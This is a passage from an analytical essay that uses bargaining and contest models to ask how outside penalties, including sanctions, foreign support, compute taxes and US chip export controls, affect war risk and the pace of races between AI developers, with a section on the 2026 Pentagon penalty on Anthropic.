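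|---|---|---|
| Makes a threat that nobody believes | 0.65 | 37.5% |
| Arms A, adding 0.05 to its odds | 0.70 | 37.5% |
| Announces a flat penalty of 0.1 on B | 0.70 | 25% |
| Announces sanctions that double B's costs | 0.85 | 43.75% |

The second row is neutrality. The third is partial offset, where the larger demand cancels only part of the penalty's effect on the risk, and the last is a backfire. A researcher who counted only wars could not tell whether the measure had done nothing, as in the first row, or A's demand had cancelled its effect, as in the second. Recording only demands would not distinguish the second row from the third.

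Most research on these questions counts conflicts but not demands. Wars are easier to observe than demands, which governments often make in private and revise during talks. If B quietly gives in, there may be no dispute to record.

### Trade and investment between rivals

When a war would cut off trade, both sides lose, so the models predict a much lower risk of conflict. In the running example, a loss of 0.1 on each side cut the risk from 37.5% to 12.5% and left A's demand unchanged. If trading partners fought as often as other countries, that evidence would be hard to reconcile with partial offset.

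Countries that trade more with each other seem to fight less. Multiple studies have found fewer militarised disputes (threats, displays or uses of military force) between them. Gartzke and colleagues accepted this pattern, even though they argued that the value of trade would change what rivals demand rather than lower the risk of conflict.

But peace may also cause trade. Firms have reason to avoid buying from or building factories in a country that may soon be at war with their own, and governments that expect a war may want to depend less on the enemy. Either would produce the same correlation even if trade did nothing to prevent wars. A change in trade with a non-political cause, such as a new shipping route, would provide better evidence.

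Even if trade does prevent wars, the correlation doesn't tell us whether it works through the fear of losing trade or through signalling.

Counting disputes also doesn't show how trade affects the terms of a settlement. Suppose B would lose 0.2 of the prize if trade stopped and A would lose nothing. A then demands 0.75, with a 12.5% risk of conflict. If each side would lose 0.1 instead, the risk is the same but A demands only 0.65. Researchers who only counted disputes would see no difference between these two pairs of countries, although B does much worse in the first. To check whether a country demands more when its rival depends more on their trade, researchers could compare settlements between countries that depend on each other equally with settlements where only one depends on the other.

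### Third-party sanctions

Sanctions fall mainly on one side, so they should be a better test. In *Sanctioning violence*, Peterson and Drury (2011) studied pairs of states from 1914 to 2000. They found that after a country was sanctioned, states with no part in the sanctions became more likely to start militarised disputes with it, especially if the sanctions came from a large democracy. They argue that sanctions lower the barriers to using violence against the target.

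In the running example, this would lower A's cost of fighting, which raises both its demand and the risk. But if sanctions lower A's cost by 0.05 and also add a flat 0.05 to B's, A demands 0.70 and the risk stays at 37.5%. The net effect on the risk therefore depends on whether sanctions lower A's cost of fighting more than they raise B's.

The finding is weak evidence on whether the threat of sanctions can prevent a war, even though it seems to show sanctions backfiring. The countries were already under sanctions when others turned on them, and such sanctions discourage B from fighting only if B expects a settlement to end them. They may also weaken B's army and so improve A's odds. And a country that bullies its neighbours is likely to attract both sanctions and military threats, even if neither causes the other.

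Other research looks at the country that imposes the sanctions, known as the sender. In *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, Lektzian and Sprecher (2007) ask whether sanctions can replace military force by showing how determined the sender is, or tend to make force more likely. According to Peterson and Drury, scholars have shown that senders, particularly democracies, are more likely to use force against the targets of their sanctions. But in this research the sender is one of the rivals rather than an outsider. A serious dispute could also lead a government to impose sanctions and later use force, even if the sanctions did not raise the risk.

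In civil wars, the effect of sanctions seems to depend on their type. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) reports that general economic sanctions often prompt protests and embolden violent opponents of the government, which typically responds with more repression. The two-sided model doesn't account for the possibility that sanctions meant to restrain a government in one dispute can start another at home.

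Sanctions aimed at military capability, especially arms embargoes, are the most likely to get the parties to a war to fight less and agree to negotiate. The foundation cites evidence that they work even better when combined with economic punishment. This is consistent with the earlier result that an embargo can make war more likely, because that result is about whether a war starts and holds only if B arms in secret.

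### Why sanctioned countries make a poor comparison

Outsiders tend to threaten penalties where a conflict already looks likely. Suppose some disputes have a 37.5% risk of war and others a 10% risk, and an outsider threatens a penalty only in the first kind. If the penalty cuts the risk to 25%, it prevents a third of the wars. But war is still two and a half times as common in disputes with a penalty as in disputes without one, so penalties would appear to cause wars in a simple comparison.

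Researchers can adjust for visible signs of danger, such as past fighting or a disputed border, but not for intelligence reports or other information that only the outsider had and that may have led it to act.

Successful threats are also easy to miss. A target that would give in to sanctions has good reason to do so as soon as they are threatened. The sanctions that go ahead are then disproportionately those that the target had already decided it could bear. Data on imposed sanctions will therefore understate how useful threats are.

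A different bias comes from how senders choose their targets. *Sanctions and Alternate Markets* argues that a sender is more likely to threaten or impose sanctions on a country that depends on its trade, but only if that country has little ability to redirect the lost trade elsewhere. If so, many of the sanctions on record would have hit countries with unusually much to lose. These countries may fight less because they also stand to lose more in a war, which would make sanctions look more effective than they are. We also learn little about how a country with other suppliers would respond.

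The biases run in different directions, and nothing guarantees that they cancel.

One way to study the effect of threats is to follow countries that haven't been punished but might be. In *Rethinking Economic Sanction Success*, Petrescu (2007) starts with militarised disputes in which one country was sanctioned, then examines the later disputes of that country, the others involved and similar countries elsewhere. If governments learn from the example that fighting can bring sanctions, part of the benefit will appear only among the similar countries. The threat of sanctions is closer to the penalty in the models than sanctions already in force are, but Petrescu too counts disputes. If similar countries fought less, we still wouldn't know whether their rivals had begun to demand more from them.

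### Foreign support for one side

The clearest prediction from neutrality is about foreign support for minorities. Cetinyan's data fit that prediction, but the findings of *Ethno-nationalist Triads* on large minorities with kin abroad do not.

Sambanis and colleagues think foreign support causes civil wars, and they offer two statistical tests. They could not test the claim directly because researchers had recorded interventions only in conflicts already under way, and no one had listed the promises made to groups that stayed at peace.

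Their first test uses the Cold War as a stand-in for the expectation of help, since the two superpowers often backed opposite sides in local conflicts. Earlier research had found more civil war in ethnically polarised countries, those with a few large groups rather than many small ones. Sambanis and colleagues divided each country's history into five-year periods and found that polarisation was associated with civil war only during the Cold War. The result held when they extended the data to 2015, which gave them 102 periods of war after the Cold War and 93 during it.

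This suggests that foreign rivalry can turn ethnic divisions into wars, but not that the expectation of help made war more common overall. In the original data, there was a civil war in 102 of 822 country periods during the Cold War (12%) and in 57 of 274 afterwards (21%). Many other things also changed around 1990. The main test counts every period that contains a war, not only those in which one began, so a long war counts several times. Foreign support is known to prolong wars, which could explain part of the pattern even if such support never started a war.

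The second test concerns which small conflicts become large ones. Of 296 conflicts that had killed at least 25 people in a year, 94 grew into civil wars, a category that generally required 1,000 deaths. Escalation was more likely if a foreign country sent troops to help the rebels and less likely if it sent them to help the government, although the second result was weaker and, in the simplest comparison, held only for ethnic conflicts. Both results remained when the researchers compared conflicts within the same country, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between countries.

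These are correlations, as Sambanis and colleagues acknowledge, and foreign governments may send troops to help rebels whose war is already growing. Foreign troops can also push deaths past 1,000 by themselves, even if the two sides are no further from a settlement. But this wouldn't explain why the correlation is reversed for troops sent to help governments. More importantly, every conflict in the sample had already turned violent, so the sample includes only cases where B refused A's demand. It can't be used to test neutrality, which is a claim about how often B refuses.

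A 2016 study by David Cunningham, cited by Sambanis and colleagues, gives better evidence on whether conflicts start. It found that governments with significant military and political support from the United States were less likely to face violent challenges. If American support only improved a government's odds of winning, neutrality predicts that the government would treat its opponents worse and face just as many rebellions. The support may also increase the losses rebels would suffer, which would lower the risk. Or the United States may prefer to support governments that would have been stable anyway.

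Sambanis and colleagues raise the possibility that governments with such support repress minorities more, so that there are fewer civil wars but minorities suffer more. That suffering would partly offset the benefit of fewer wars, but the result would look like a success in a study that measured only wars.

### Why support might start a war

The theory in Sambanis and colleagues also explains how a promise of support could cause a war even if nobody has private information and both sides keep their word. In their model, a region wants to break away from a state, and a foreign sponsor promises it economic aid if it succeeds. A settlement can give the region more money, but only war can bring it independence and the sponsor's aid.

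Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, or 0.2 together. If the aid and self-rule are together worth more than 0.4 of the prize to the region, war adds more than 0.2 on average to the two sides' total payoff. That outweighs the 0.2 lost to fighting, so no settlement satisfies both sides. The promise of aid reduces their combined loss from war because it raises the region's payoff from fighting without taking anything from the state.

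The result holds only if the state cannot sell the region its independence. If the state could let the region go in return for part of the aid, both would do better than by fighting. States are rarely willing to do this, but then the difficulty of trading territory for money helps cause the fighting, along with the sponsor's promise.

Angola suggests another way that support can start a war. Before its civil war, several factions expected foreign help, and Sambanis and colleagues cite a historian who concluded that this led each faction to believe it had a good chance of winning. Neutrality then fails because the sides no longer agree on the odds, as also happens when support is secret.

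### A study that records demands as well as wars

Vogt, Gleditsch and Cederman (2021), in *From Claims to Violence*, recorded what ethnic movements demanded and whether civil war followed. Their data cover 668 organisations representing 158 ethnic groups in 40 countries between 1946 and 2013. They chose the countries at random, 20 with ethnic civil wars and 20 without.

They scored each demand by its distance from the existing situation. A demand for a place in national government counts as one step if the group has none. A demand for regional autonomy counts as another, and a demand for secession by a group with no territorial rights counts as two. Each movement gets the score of its most radical organisation, on a scale from 0 to 3.

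Larger demands went with more wars. Each further step up in demands raised the odds of a civil war by about 63%, after adjusting for the group's political status, earlier violence and other factors. There were only 70 outbreaks, in about 0.6% of the years observed, so one more step would raise a group's yearly risk from the average of about 0.6% to about 1%.

Movements might make radical demands because they already expect a war. To check this, Vogt and colleagues used each movement's demands from its first year. Those demands still predicted war, even though the movements that went to war had been active for more than twenty years on average before the war began. This makes it less likely that the demands simply reflected plans to fight, but movements that were radical from the start may also differ in ways the data don't cover.

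An outside measure can lead one side to demand more without making war more likely, because the effect on risk depends on why the demand rose. In the running example, if A raised its demand from 0.65 to 0.70 for reasons of its own, the risk of war would rise from 37.5% to 50%, but if it did so in response to a flat penalty on B, the risk would fall to 25%.

Many demands in the data seem to have had little to do with the balance of power. Vogt and colleagues found that movements demand more when more organisations compete to represent the same group. In East Pakistan, the National Awami Party called for full regional autonomy in its 1965 manifesto. The rival Awami League answered in 1966 with a programme that would have given the region its own currency, taxes and militia. The League won a clear majority there in 1970, the army cracked down, and the war that followed ended in independence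 for Bangladesh. A manifesto written to win supporters from a rival party differs from A's best offer in the model.

Vogt and colleagues also included the number of links each group has to ethnic kin in other countries, though only as a control variable. Groups with more links were more likely to end up in a civil war but did not make significantly larger demands, which is the reverse of what neutrality predicts.

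This result counts against neutrality, but less than it first appears to. Groups with kin abroad do not necessarily get help from them, and kin may also offer refuge across the border, which raises the risk in the models too. The result is also fragile, because having more links was associated with fewer outbreaks when the researchers looked at individual organisations instead of whole groups. That association was no longer statistically significant once they compared organisations within the same country and year.

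Vogt and colleagues may have found no effect on demands because of how they measured them. Cetinyan's model implies that a state that fears foreign intervention may already have given the minority seats in government or a region to run. Vogt and colleagues measure demands from that starting point and hold the group's political status constant, so such concessions would appear in the group's status and not as larger demands. To detect them, a study would have to treat the group's status as an outcome, alongside its demands and the outbreak of war.

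### Which predictions fit the evidence?

Neutrality is hard to confirm because it predicts no change in risk, and data on rare events often show no change by chance. Suppose a data set would contain about 70 outbreaks without any penalty, and a penalty applied to half of the observations prevents a third of the wars in that half, as the flat penalty does in the running example. We would then expect about 35 outbreaks in the half without the penalty and 23 in the half with it. By a rough calculation, a standard test would detect this difference only about a third of the time. Finding no effect in data like these is therefore weak evidence that changes in demands offset the whole penalty.

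Cetinyan's data are better evidence that outside support changes what the sides demand but not the risk of war, because he looked at how states treat minorities as well as at rebellion. But the results on ethnic kin and on American support for governments suggest that outside support can change that risk. Support probably leaves the risk unchanged when it affects only the odds of winning, but much real support also changes what the sides would lose by fighting.

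Evidence for partial offset would have to show that the same penalty both worsened B's terms and made war less likely. None of these studies shows that. The peace between trading partners fits the prediction that war becomes less likely, but it is uncertain whether trade causes peace or peace causes trade, and the studies don't record the terms. The case for partial offset therefore rests mostly on the models.

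More evidence links outside measures, including third-party sanctions and troops sent to help rebels, with conflict. But sanctions already in force are not a penalty for fighting, and troops help one side win. Neither tests whether a penalty that multiplies B's hidden costs makes war more likely. To test that, researchers would need to compare threats of a fixed loss with threats whose damage depends on the target, and include disputes that ended quietly because B gave in.

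## Does a penalty on one AI developer slow its rivals?

In the disputes described so far, a penalty on one side led its rival to demand more. Companies racing to build more capable AI systems usually make no demands of each other. If a government makes computing power more expensive for one of them, the others respond by changing how much they spend on research and how many risks they take. The penalty could slow the company it hits and speed up a competitor.

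Economists model races like this as contests, in which rivals spend effort to raise their chance of winning a prize and cannot recover that effort. The contest below is standard, but the calculations that connect it to penalties and to a deal between the developers do not come from any of the works named in this section. They extend the formula with α, the rival's gain.

### A race between two developers

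Two developers choose efforts e1 and e2, and each wins a prize worth 1 with a probability equal to its share of the total effort. A unit of effort costs the first developer c1 and the second c2. The first developer therefore expects

e1/(e1 + e2) − c1 × e1.

It adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as the extra chance of winning is worth. That happens where

e2/(e1 + e2)² = c1,

and for the second developer where e1/(e1 + e2)² = c2. Adding the two conditions shows that total effort is 1/(c1 + c2). Putting this back into each condition gives

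e1 = c2/(c1 + c2)² and e2 = c1/(c1 + c2)².

After paying for their effort, the developers expect c2²/(c1 + c2)² and c1²/(c1 + c2)².

Let c1 = 1 and c2 = 2. The first developer is the leader because it has the lower cost of effort. It chooses an effort of 0.222, the follower chooses 0.111, and the leader wins two times out of three.

If an outsider doubles the leader's cost, for example by taxing its computing power, the leader cuts its effort from 0.222 to 0.125, while the follower raises its own from 0.111 to 0.125. The follower tries harder because extra effort gains it more when it is less far behind. But its increase makes up for only a seventh of the leader's cut, so total effort falls from 0.333 to 0.25.

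In this contest, a penalty on the leader speeds up the follower, but a penalty on the follower slows both developers. If the follower's cost doubles from 2 to 4, it cuts its effort to 0.04, and the leader cuts its own from 0.222 to 0.16 because it can now win with less effort.

| Cost per unit of effort (first, second developer) | First developer's effort | Second developer's effort | Total effort | Saved by not racing |
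|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0.444 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.167 | 0.444 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.320 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.167 | 0.444 |

The second developer increases its effort only until the two are level. Once the first developer's cost passes 2, the second is ahead and reduces its effort, which is back to 0.111 when the cost reaches 4.

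### Fines and lost customers

Total effort falls in every row of the table because the penalty grows with the target's effort. A fine that stays the same however hard a developer races changes nobody's effort, just as an unconditional penalty left A's demand unchanged in the running example. The exception is a fine that the developer can avoid by leaving the race and that exceeds what the race is worth to it (0.444 for the leader here).

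A penalty can also make winning less valuable, for example by closing off some customers. A developer that would earn half as much from winning behaves as if its effort cost twice as much. So if nobody else serves those customers, the penalty affects effort the same way a tax would.

But a competitor will often take the lost business. Say the outsider moves a tenth of the prize from the leader to the follower, so that winning is worth 0.9 to the leader and 1.1 to the follower. The leader's effort falls from 0.222 to 0.212, while the follower's rises from 0.111 to 0.129. Total effort rises from 0.333 to 0.341. If the outsider moved the same amount from the follower to the leader, total effort would fall to 0.319. A penalty that shifts the leader's customers to the follower can therefore speed up the whole race.

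### The race as what happens if talks fail

Developers might also negotiate to slow down together. The least each would accept is what it expects to gain from racing. If they agreed to stop racing and divide the prize, they would save everything they now spend on effort, which is 0.444 of the prize when the costs are 1 and 2.

Doubling the leader's cost lowers its expected payoff from the race from 0.444 to 0.25 and raises the follower's from 0.111 to 0.25. The leader loses 0.194 and the follower gains 0.139, so α, the ratio of that gain to that loss, is about 0.71. Most of the leader's loss therefore improves the follower's position instead of adding to what a deal would save. The saving rises by just 0.056, to 0.5, while the follower's share under an even split of the saving rises from a third to a half.

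If the follower's cost doubles instead, the follower loses 0.071 and the leader gains 0.196, so α is 2.75. The developers race less, but the saving from a deal also drops to 0.32.

To see how this affects the talks, we can add a cost of racing that the follower can't observe. Racing might damage the leader's reputation with regulators by an amount that doesn't depend on how hard it races. The follower knows only that this damage is between 0 and 0.6 of the prize, with every value equally likely. The follower proposes a division of the prize, and the leader either accepts it or races.

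| Penalty | Follower's demand | Chance that talks fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 13% |
| Leader's cost of effort doubled | 0.80 | 8% |
| Follower's cost of effort doubled | 0.50 | 23% |

Here, a flat penalty on the side making the demand raises the risk, because the leader gains almost three times as much as the follower loses. The same kind of penalty never raised the risk in the running example.

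The saving is largest when the developers' costs are equal, so the talks are most likely to succeed when neither is ahead. The same holds for two armies if better weapons multiply the effect of one side's effort. Doubling the effect of a unit of effort changes the payoffs in the same way as halving its cost, so the risk of war is lowest when the armies are evenly matched. Arming the weaker side therefore lowers the risk and arming the stronger side raises it, even though both sides are risk-neutral. Neither kind of help changed the risk in the running example, but both do here because the sides also change how much they spend on fighting.

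Doubling both developers' cost per unit of effort halves their total effort but leaves their payoffs unchanged, because each does half as much at twice the unit cost. A general tax on effort would therefore slow this race without making a deal more attractive.

The contest model leaves out the main reason people worry about an AI race, which is that going faster might cause a disaster that hurts everyone. In the model, the only harm from effort is wasted money.

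### When speed endangers everyone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds that danger. Its model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each leading AI company, or lab, chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. But going faster also makes a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them would have earned.

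Three equal labs each put half of their computing power into this research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. These figures are inputs rather than findings. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, and Gan set the rewards for speed so that the labs would choose to commit half of their computing power. The useful result is how the labs respond when something changes.

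If one lab slows down a little, its rivals become more likely to win, and they may slow down or speed up in response. As the chance of winning rises, a rival whose chance is below one half gains more from each extra month of lead, which is a reason to hurry, but it also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to be careful. Gan shows that when N labs start level, the rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins.

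With two labs, that threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. With three labs, the prize has to be worth more than three times what a lab keeps, and with four, more than eight times. The baseline has three labs and a prize worth exactly three times what a lab keeps, so a small restraint on one lab doesn't change the others' speed, but a large restraint slows them.

| Limit on research share | Rivals' share if only one lab is limited | Risk if only one lab is limited | Risk if all three are limited | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved by limiting one |
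|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The limit of 0.06% is the share that would be best for the three labs jointly. It would almost stop capability research, but the labs would still finish after 69 months because their computing power keeps growing.

In the model, rivals who cut their research from 50% to 35% finish only slightly later, after about 20 months instead of 18. Their slowdown accounts for only about a quarter of the drop in risk, because the risk would have fallen from 75% to about 61% even if they had stayed at 50%. The rest comes from the restrained lab itself, whose chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. The lab would hardly accept that voluntarily, and Gan argues that even a pledge by all the labs would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

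This agrees with the simple contest when the developers start level. If both have a cost of 1 and an outsider doubles one developer's cost, the other's effort falls from 0.25 to 0.222. In that contest, a penalty makes the rival speed up only if the penalised developer starts ahead. The labs in the table's model are identical, so we can't use the table to predict what happens when a government penalises the leading lab.

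If the penalty drives one of the three labs out of the race, Gan finds that the other two would put only 11% of their computing power into capability research, with a 53% risk. That result assumes that the industry is equally dangerous at a given speed however many labs there are, so each remaining lab accounts for half of the danger instead of a third and has more reason to be careful. If each lab is instead as dangerous as before, the two would put in about 35%, as in the first row of the table, where the third lab is limited to 0.06% and so is nearly out of the race already. A government that shuts down one lab has no obvious way of knowing which assumption is closer to the truth.

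The size of all these effects depends on how dangerous the race is. A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points if the risk at full speed is 75%, but by only 21 points if it is 25%. A restriction on a single lab can therefore achieve much less when the starting risk is lower.

Labs in the model also respond to safety measures by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. This cancels about a quarter of the benefit, much as A's larger demand cancelled part of the flat penalty in the running example. Gan makes the same point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed,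 so in the model the labs have as much to gain from racing as before.

### Making computing power more expensive

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents an early model of government measures such as taxing computing power or withdrawing a subsidy for it. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. As in the contest above, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Safety determines the chance of a disaster, in which nobody gets the prize and every developer bears a cost.

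When the price rises for everyone, developers buy less for both purposes. Whether that is safer depends on how much harder it is to make a better system safe. In the model, performance grows with the computing power spent on it, raised to a power b. The odds of avoiding a disaster grow with the computing power spent on safety, raised to a power a, and shrink with performance, raised to a power θ. For identical developers, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only if

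θ > a/b.

If a and b are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. Suppose θ is 1.5 and a developer halves both kinds of spending. Its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 19%, because the system it builds is much easier to control. If θ is 0.5, the same cut lowers the odds by about 16%. A tax meant to slow the race could therefore make it more dangerous if it reduces safety work more than performance.

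Jensen and colleagues also let the price differ between developers, though they studied subsidies, not penalties. As one developer's price falls, a disaster at first becomes more likely, unless θ is low. If the price falls far enough, the others can no longer compete, and the favoured developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. Raising one developer's price would therefore make a disaster less likely in the range where lowering it makes one more likely.

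When better systems are much harder to make safe, subsidising the more productive developer is safer than giving the same subsidy to the less productive one, because a bigger lead relieves the pressure to cut corners. (If θ is very high, it is safest to subsidise neither.) By the same reasoning, a penalty on the leader could be dangerous because it narrows the lead. A closer race gave the developers more to gain from a deal in the simple contest, but it may also make them more reckless if they don't reach one.

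In the model, an outsider's subsidy to the more careful developer reliably lowers the risk only if the other developer thinks safety is almost free and only the winner can cause a disaster. When the two developers differ less, the subsidy can increase the risk, because the less careful developer takes more extra risks to keep up than the careful one would have taken if it were behind. A penalty on a reckless developer could have a similar effect if that developer responds by cutting its safety budget first.

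These claims rest on numerical solutions at many combinations of parameters, not on proofs, and the model lets developers choose only once. Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, gives only weak support to changing prices for one or more developers. It suggests that subsidies or taxes tied to a developer's behavior, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, would probably work much better. A developer facing a higher price can respond by spending less on safety, but it has a reason not to if being careful would earn the money back.

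### If one developer has to stop

A severe penalty might make a developer stop altogether. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two identical firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. While either is still advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

If the danger is low compared with the profits from a better system, each firm carries on whatever the other does. If the danger is high, each prefers to stop, but only if its rival stops too. Fudenberg and Koh quote a discussion at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

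The paper does not consider a penalty on one firm, but its formulas show how the rival would respond. In one example, the firms share a growing market according to how advanced each is, and the danger rises over time. With one set of the paper's parameters, both firms race until time 3.5 and then stop together. If an outsider forced one firm to stop at time 2, the other would continue alone only until about 2.8. If the outsider stopped it at the start, the other would continue until about 1.9.

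The remaining firm stops earlier because it already has most of the market. Going further would win it few extra customers, while the danger would keep growing. The leader in the simple contest eased off for the same reason when its rival's costs rose. But the remaining firm doesn't stop immediately, because some progress is profitable even without competition.

The remaining firm also has to know that its rival has stopped. When firms learn of each other's decisions only after a delay, a firm that stops first loses ground until the other notices. In another of the paper's examples, if the news takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster, even though both would prefer to stop together. If a firm suspects strongly enough that its rival would not stop under any circumstances, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.

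A public order to one firm could therefore reassure its rival in a way that a private promise cannot, because the rival no longer has to guess whether the firm has stopped. In that dangerous setting, a rational rival would then stop too. An outsider that orders only one firm to stop still takes a risk, because the other may be the kind that never stops. The order must also actually halt the first firm, since a fine that leaves it racing would not reassure the second.

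### The Pentagon's penalty on Anthropic

In 2026 the US government penalised a single AI developer, Anthropic. On 27 February, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having it labelled a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic had refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The label required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic and put at risk a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

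The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts split. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that on 27 August a federal judge in California permanently blocked one designation as illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) says that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but that this ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October.

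Neither sympathy nor caution stopped Anthropic's rivals from working with the Pentagon. By 1 May, as Harris and Cho report, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems, but not from Anthropic. It might have made some of these agreements even without the penalty on Anthropic, since it had already signed contracts with four AI companies, including Anthropic, in July 2025. The agreements also show only that rivals were willing to sell to the Pentagon, not that they spent more on research or took more risks.

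In terms of the contest, the government moved part of the prize from one developer to others. This speeds up the race as a whole if the penalised developer was ahead and slows it if the developer was behind. It is hard to tell which effect to expect when more than two companies are racing and their positions change every few months.

The penalty may also have been too small to matter. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but that is the company's own estimate in a case it is trying to win. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, about 400 times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract. Harris and Cho describe a surge in public use of Claude after the government acted, which would have offset some of the loss. The Commerce Department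 reportedly added export controls on two of Anthropic's models on 12 June, but it lifted them 18 days later.

Even a much larger penalty of this kind would be a poor test of the models, because it depended on what Anthropic would let the Pentagon do with Claude, not on how fast Anthropic was moving. Slowing research would not have ended the penalty for Anthropic or protected its rivals from a similar one.

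## Do compute restrictions on one country work like a cost of conflict?

Governments can also make it harder for a whole country to get computing power, or compute. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, and of equipment for making them, to China. Supporters hope this will keep China behind in AI. Critics fear it will push China to race harder, or even to use force before it falls too far behind.

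These controls are imposed by one of the two bargaining parties, not by an outsider. In the running example, the United States is A and China is B. The United States can therefore offer to lift the controls as part of a deal, and China can respond with controls of its own.

### What each side has done since 2024

In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened restrictions on chip technology, China banned the export of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. These materials are used in semiconductors and weapons. According to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), China put controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, after President Trump announced global tariffs, and broadened them that October. Trump and Xi Jinping then reached a trade truce in South Korea, and China suspended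 the measures for a year.

The truce lasted through three summits in 2026, but the dispute over chips continued. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. A day later, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China.

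Retaliation is the most visible part of this record. China imposed its minerals ban in direct response to chip restrictions, while its rare-earth controls of April 2025 followed tariffs and are weaker evidence about the effects of chip restrictions. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and its export controls helped pressure Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

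It is harder to tell whether the chip controls changed what either side demands. By November 2026, the United States wanted China to buy more farm goods, ease its curbs on rare earths and release two detained Americans, while Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan. But HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reports that China was on track only with its soybean purchases. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier levels, and neither American was free.

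This record doesn't seem to match the larger demands and concessions in the running example, although nobody knows what the United States would have demanded without chip controls. China's hold over minerals may also have cancelled any effect on American demands, since equal penalties on both sides lower the risk but leave A's demand unchanged. One of the American demands is for relief from Chinese controls, so it isn't evidence that the chip controls made the United States bolder.

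The evidence on China's pace is weaker still. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to China after the latest American rules, which would slow Chinese AI companies for a while. Huawei is trying to catch up with Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, but China would probably want its own chip industry even without the controls. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

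The contest model shows how controls could still cause a domestic chip programme. Suppose each unit of effort costs the leader 1 and the follower 1.25. The follower then expects to gain 0.198 of the prize from the race. If controls raise its cost to 2, it expects only 0.111, so making chips that restore the old cost would be worth 0.086 to it. A programme that costs 0.05 is now worthwhile, although it would have gained the follower nothing when the follower could import equally good chips.

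If the leader instead keeps selling older chips, so that the follower's cost is 1.5, the follower's expected payoff is 0.16. The chip programme would then add less than 0.04, so the follower does better to keep buying. This supports the distinction Trump appears to draw, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, between the most sophisticated chips and less advanced ones. But the older chips also let the follower put in 0.16 units of effort instead of 0.111. If its government would pay for the programme anyway, perhaps for military reasons, the sales only make the follower faster.

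### Would a settlement end the loss?

How much the controls lower the risk depends on whether B could end them by settling. Suppose they reduce B's payoff from a conflict by 0.1 and A gains nothing from them.

| What B loses from the controls | A's demand | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in a conflict, nothing under a settlement | 0.70 | 25% |
| 0.1 in a conflict, 0.05 under a settlement | 0.675 | 31.25% |
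| 0.1 either way | 0.65 | 37.5% |
| 0.05 in a conflict, 0.1 under a settlement | 0.625 | 43.75% |

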